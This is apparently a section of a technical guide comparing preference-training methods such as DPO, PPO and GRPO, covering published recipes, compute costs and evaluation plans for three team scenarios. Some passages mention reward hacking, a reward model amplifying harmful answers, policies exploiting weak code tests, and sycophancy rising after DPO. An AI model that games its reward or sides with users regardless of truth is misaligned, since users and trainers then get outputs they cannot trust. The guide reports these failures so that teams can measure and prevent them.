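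Public comparisons on large models are scarce. Xu and colleagues' 2024 code experiments, which used a 34-billion-parameter model, are a rare direct test above 30 billion. Li notes that *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but at a single scale. A ranking from a 1.5-billion-parameter model may not hold for one fifty times larger.

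| Study | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PPO, DPO and iterative DPO on code and dialogue, 7B to 34B | PPO led on code at 13B and above, and by less in dialogue | DPO collapsed on CodeContests, and the code feedback differed between methods |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO and DPO with the same labels on five datasets, 13B | PPO led by 0.7 points on average | Computation not measured |
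| Li | Eight main methods and 19 alternatives to DPO, 0.5B to 7B | SGRPO led DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5B, and no alternative significantly beat DPO | No online method at 7B, and answer format affected the rankings |
| Stylianou and colleagues | GRPO and DPO at four values of β, 0.5B and 1.5B | GRPO nearly always kept to the format, while DPO often broke it | GRPO trained about six times as long, and the β = 0 result for DPO is unexplained |
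| *f-GRPO and Beyond* | Stored-data, online and hybrid methods for safety, 1.5B and 7B | GRPO did poorly, and a hybrid reduced reward hacking | Online results depend on the safety reward |
| *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* | DPO and PPO with three seeds, 8B | PPO balanced the two goals better, while DPO's weights were more consistent | Similarity of weights is an indirect measure of behaviour |
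| Mohammadi and colleagues | GRPO and DPO on mathematical reasoning, 1.5B to 14B | GRPO's explanations scored higher at 14B | 200 test questions, and no direct test of faithfulness |
| *StatLLaMA* | GRPO and DPO on a statistics model | DPO gave better results overall | Some starting models differed |

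## Choosing a method for a given project

Neither family of methods won every comparison, and the quality of the data and the reward often mattered more than the choice of loss function. Lambert says the same about most training on human feedback, and adds that the choice of algorithm mainly affects stability, efficiency and the amount of engineering. A team should therefore consider its feedback before its budget and staff.

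### Five questions

The table lists the questions in the order to ask them. Earlier answers override later ones. For example, a large sampling budget is no use without a way to evaluate the samples.

| Question | Answer | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What form does the feedback take? | Pairs | DPO | It uses pairs as they are |
| | Single responses marked good or bad | KTO | It needs no pairs |
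| | Scores on stored responses | QRPO, or REBEL with two responses per prompt | Both learn from scores directly |
| | A program that checks answers | GRPO or RLOO | The program can score any new response |
| Can new responses get feedback? | No | Offline methods | Nothing can judge a rollout |
| | Yes, and people agree with it | Online DPO or policy gradient | Training can correct the model's current mistakes |
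| | Yes, but its quality is unknown | Offline methods first | Repeated sampling compounds the judge's errors |
| How far are the stored responses from the model's own? | Close | Offline DPO | The pairs concern text the model really writes |
| | Far | Fine-tuning on the chosen responses, or new pairs | DPO would mostly adjust text the model never writes |
| How many rollouts can the team afford? | None | Offline methods | They need generation only for evaluation |
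| | A few per prompt | Iterative DPO | It can generate each round in one large batch |
| | Several per prompt throughout training | GRPO or online DPO | The samples stay close to the current policy |
| Who can debug an RL run? | Nobody | Offline DPO | Reruns are cheap and there are fewer parts to break |
| | Someone with time to watch it | Policy gradient | That person can stop a failing run early |

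A team that already has ratings should keep them, even if it starts by turning them into pairs. Matrenok and colleagues point out that both responses in a pair may be better than what the current model writes. The model could then learn from either, but DPO still pushes one down relative to the other.

To answer the second question, the team should have people compare about 500 pairs of responses written by the current model, then check how often its reward model agrees with them. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 2 percentage points. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model that agrees with people 70% of the time is close to the most that can be expected, and one that agrees 60% of the time falls well short.

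The team can answer the third question with one pass over the data, computing the average log-probability per token of the stored responses under the supervised model and comparing it with the same average for responses the model generates. A large gap is a reason for caution about offline DPO but doesn't rule it out. Some developers have trained successfully on other models' responses when the chosen response was much better than the rejected one.

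For the fourth, the number of rollouts is the number of updates times the prompts per update times the responses per prompt. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a group of Swiss public institutions, gives a rough idea of speed. The online DPO run on the smaller model took 948 updates with 256 prompts each and 12 responses per prompt, or 2.9 million rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens. It finished in under 12 hours on 24 nodes. At four GPUs per node, that is at least 2,500 rollouts per GPU-hour, counting the time for judging and training. An 8-GPU machine would produce about 20,000 an hour at that rate, though a small team's software will probably be slower. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate was about 280 per GPU-hour.

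A team needs someone who can tell a bug from a bad method, or it may reject a method that works. The Apertus team added a final stage that trained the model to follow the project's charter, a published set of principles. This stage seemed to hurt the larger model's performance in mathematics, so they left it out of the release. They later traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings between two training runs, and training was stable once they fixed the settings.

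### What developers did

Published recipes mostly combine the two methods. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) with several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) trained Tülu 3, released the same year, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is policy gradient training on tasks that a program can check.

AI2 kept that order for its next models, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than the recipe for Llama 3.1 used. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers tried five DPO learning rates between 8 × 10^-7 and 2.5 × 10^-6, and 2 × 10^-6 worked best.

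Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, train their reasoning models with DPO before RL. Further supervised training on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made their model worse. Training with DPO on the same text, paired with much weaker responses from Qwen3 0.6B, helped. They say this took the model beyond what imitation could teach and prepared it for RL. They also had to tune the size of the DPO dataset, because stopping early gave better models.

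According to the developers' time records, a full sweep of DPO learning rates on the 32-billion-parameter model took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, although cluster faults stretched it over several days. The first RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems. Even with 20 of the 28 machines generating data, the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for it. The developers later continued their best RL run for 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at their assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

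Apertus 1.5 reverses the order, with RLVR first and DPO after it. The first Apertus models reportedly used QRPO. Online DPO was enough for the new 8-billion-parameter model, but online DPO alone led to short, brittle responses on the 70-billion-parameter model, so Xu, Turki and colleagues put a round of offline DPO before it. For that round, 24 models answered each of about 246,000 prompts, and a language model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, with an average gap of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

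| Model | Order after supervised fine-tuning | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | DPO, RLVR | – |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, RLVR | Imitation had stopped helping, and DPO prepares the model for RL |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | RLVR, online DPO, charter training | Online DPO was enough for general quality |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | RLVR, offline DPO, online DPO | Online DPO alone gave short, brittle responses |

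Preference training raised the smaller Apertus model's average score on a development benchmark suite from 49.3% to 54.8%, and the larger model's from 55.3% to 61.2%. But the Olmo and Apertus models differ in data, size and purpose, so their results don't show which order is better.

Anyone copying these recipes should check what β multiplies. Apertus used β = 25 offline and β = 0.1 online. The offline loss divides each response's log-probability by its length, so β = 25 has about the same effect as β = 0.1 in ordinary DPO for a 250-token response, or β = 0.025 for a 1,000-token response.

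Even open training recipes have gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat AI2's RLVR training of OLMo 2. The logged configurations were not public, and the published commands used a learning rate of 5 × 10^-7, while the names of AI2's experiments gave 7 × 10^-7 and 9 × 10^-7. The closed laboratories behind the strongest models publish far less, too little to show which method works best at that scale.

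### A small team with 20,000 pairs

A team with 20,000 stored pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model and one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs should try offline DPO first. The model and optimiser need about 128 GB of the machine's 640 GB if the reference log-probabilities are stored in advance. By the earlier count of operations, one pass over the pairs takes about 1.8 GPU-hours for 1,000-token responses, or 13 minutes on the whole machine. Real runs will be slower, but *WildTrace* (2026) describes a DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with eight GPUs and a dataset more than ten times as large.

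The team should set aside 1,000 pairs whose prompts do not appear in the rest of the data. A reasonable pilot then has six runs, testing β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with learning rates of 5 × 10^-7 and 10^-6. These settings are based on a 60-run sweep of offline DPO on the smaller Apertus model, in which the ten best configurations were within 0.5 points of each other. None of these ten had a β of 0.5 or more, nine used one of the two learning rates above, and batch size made little difference. The six pilot runs take about 80 minutes by the same count. With batches of 64, each run has about 297 updates, and the team can save a checkpoint every 30 updates.

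At every checkpoint, the model answers 500 held-out prompts and a judge compares its answers with the starting model's. The win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. A run should stop when the win rate has fallen 5 points below its peak or after one pass over the data, whichever comes first.

If the best checkpoint wins less than 55% of the time, the result is barely distinguishable from a tie, and the stored pairs may be too far from what the model writes. The team should then train a reward model on the same pairs and test it on the 1,000 pairs set aside. If the reward model passes, the team should run one round of iterative DPO. Eight new responses to each of 20,000 prompts would mean 160,000 rollouts, which would take about eight hours at the Apertus rate.

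### A team with a test suite for code

The second team has 5,000 programming tasks with tests, a model of the same size and 32 GPUs. Its first choice is GRPO or RLOO, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model should write eight programs for each task. Ettinger and colleagues used such a check to drop tasks that the model passed at least six times out of eight (a pass rate above 62.5%).

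Very hard tasks are also a problem because few groups of attempts contain both a pass and a failure. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups are mixed in this way if the pass rate is 50%, 57% if it is 10%, and only 8% if it is 1%. If fewer than a third of the groups are mixed, the team should add easier tasks or reward the share of tests passed. The Olmo team experimented with both this reward and a pass-or-fail reward.

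The reliability of the tests also needs checking. People should read 100 programs that passed. Even if all 100 are correct, as many as 3% of passing programs could be wrong, and training would make such errors more common, so people should also read 100 from the trained policy. Tests written by a language model need extra care. The Olmo team ran such tests against a solution, kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of them, and deleted the tests it failed. If the solution is wrong, this procedure can delete the tests that would have revealed the error.

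For the pilot, the team can borrow the settings of a small RL experiment in the Apertus work: 200 updates, 64 prompts per update, eight rollouts per prompt, no KL penalty, a leave-one-out baseline, and rollouts from a policy at most two versions old. Generating the resulting 102,400 programs would take about an hour and a quarter on 32 GPUs at the Apertus rate. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering would take several times as long.

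The team should run offline DPO as a control. The programs from the first check already include a correct and an incorrect answer for every mixed task, so the team can form the preference pairs without generating more. The team then tests the GRPO and DPO models on 500 held-out tasks. If GRPO leads by less than 3 points, the difference could be chance, and DPO with occasionally refreshed samples is the cheaper choice.

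The full run should stop if the held-out pass rate hasn't improved for 100 updates, or if it falls while the training reward keeps rising. It also needs a fixed budget, because progress may not level off. The smaller Apertus model was still improving after 480 RL updates.

During online training with tools, the model can act on other systems, so a team that runs programs the model writes should isolate those programs from the network before training starts.

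### A team reducing harmful answers

The third team wants fewer harmful answers and has a reward model it doesn't trust. It also has 6,000 human-labelled pairs on harmful prompts and 6,000 on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. Its first choice should be offline DPO on the human labels. Each pair on a harmful prompt should contain a refusal and a harmful answer, because pairs of two refusals can lower the refusal rate. For the harmless prompts, the helpful answer is the chosen response and the refusal is the rejected one.

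The team should hold off on using the reward model to choose responses, because this can amplify the reward model's errors. Suppose it gives its highest scores to one kind of harmful answer, which the current model writes once in 1,000 responses. If the team samples eight responses per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, about 0.8% of the chosen responses will be harmful answers of this kind, eight times the rate in the model's own output. The next round then starts from a model trained on those responses.

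The pilot should use 2,000 preference pairs, half from harmful prompts and half from harmless ones, and test every checkpoint on 1,000 held-out prompts of each kind. With 1,000 prompts, a fall in harmful answers from 5% to 3% is a little over two standard errors, so smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The run should stop if harmful answers rise clearly above the starting rate, or if refusals of harmless prompts rise by more than 2 percentage points.

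Meanwhile, people can compare 500 pairs of the model's new responses, again with half on each kind of prompt. The team can move to online training with a KL penalty if, in both halves, the reward model agrees with these people about as often as they agree with each other. Both halves matter because a reward model that always scores refusals higher would do well on the harmful prompts and badly on the others. The team has to repeat the comparison after every round because the policy's responses change.

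If the reward model fails but a strong language model is available, that model can provide written feedback instead. In the charter stage of Apertus, a judge writes one or two sentences on how to improve each response. The model then recomputes the probabilities of its response with that feedback in the prompt, and is trained to move towards those probabilities without the feedback. The judge is instructed to avoid teaching the model to refuse too much. This stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 128 GPUs. The method still depends on how well the judge recognises harm, so the same tests apply.

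### Judging the result

The final judge should be independent of the training reward. People are the best judges, and the usual substitute is a language model from a different family. The judge should see each pair of responses in both orders, because language models can favour a response for its position. They can also favour their own writing. The model that scored the offline Apertus data was one of the 24 that wrote the responses. It supplied 21.6% of the chosen responses, more than any other model, although another model had a higher average score. Xu, Turki and colleagues say they can't rule out self-preference.

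The most useful chart plots each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model on the horizontal axis and its independent win rate on the vertical axis. If two runs both reach 60%, one at a divergence of 15 and the other at 60, the first is the better choice because it changed the model less. The chart also shows whether a run's win rate has peaked and started to fall. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a policy that writes longer responses can have a higher total even if its divergence per token is no higher. The chart should therefore also show each checkpoint's average response length and length-corrected win rate.

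A higher win rate can hide damage elsewhere, so the team should set limits before training for everything that must not get worse. These include:

- harmful prompts answered and harmless prompts refused, as separate figures
- scores on mathematics, coding and factual questions, with both a strict and a flexible answer parser
- the share of responses that are empty, repetitive or cut off
- sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user whether or not the user is right

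Sycophancy can change without anyone training for it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. The rate was higher after training only on pairs of strong and weak models' responses than after training only on pairs labelled by a GPT judge. Strong-weak pairs are cheap to make because they need no judge, but a team that uses them should test for sycophancy.

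Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates its score. The small team's pilot produces about 60 checkpoints. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still look about 5 points better than average on 500 prompts. The real inflation is smaller because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so the errors are partly shared. The team should still keep a second set of prompts to use only once, to compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model.
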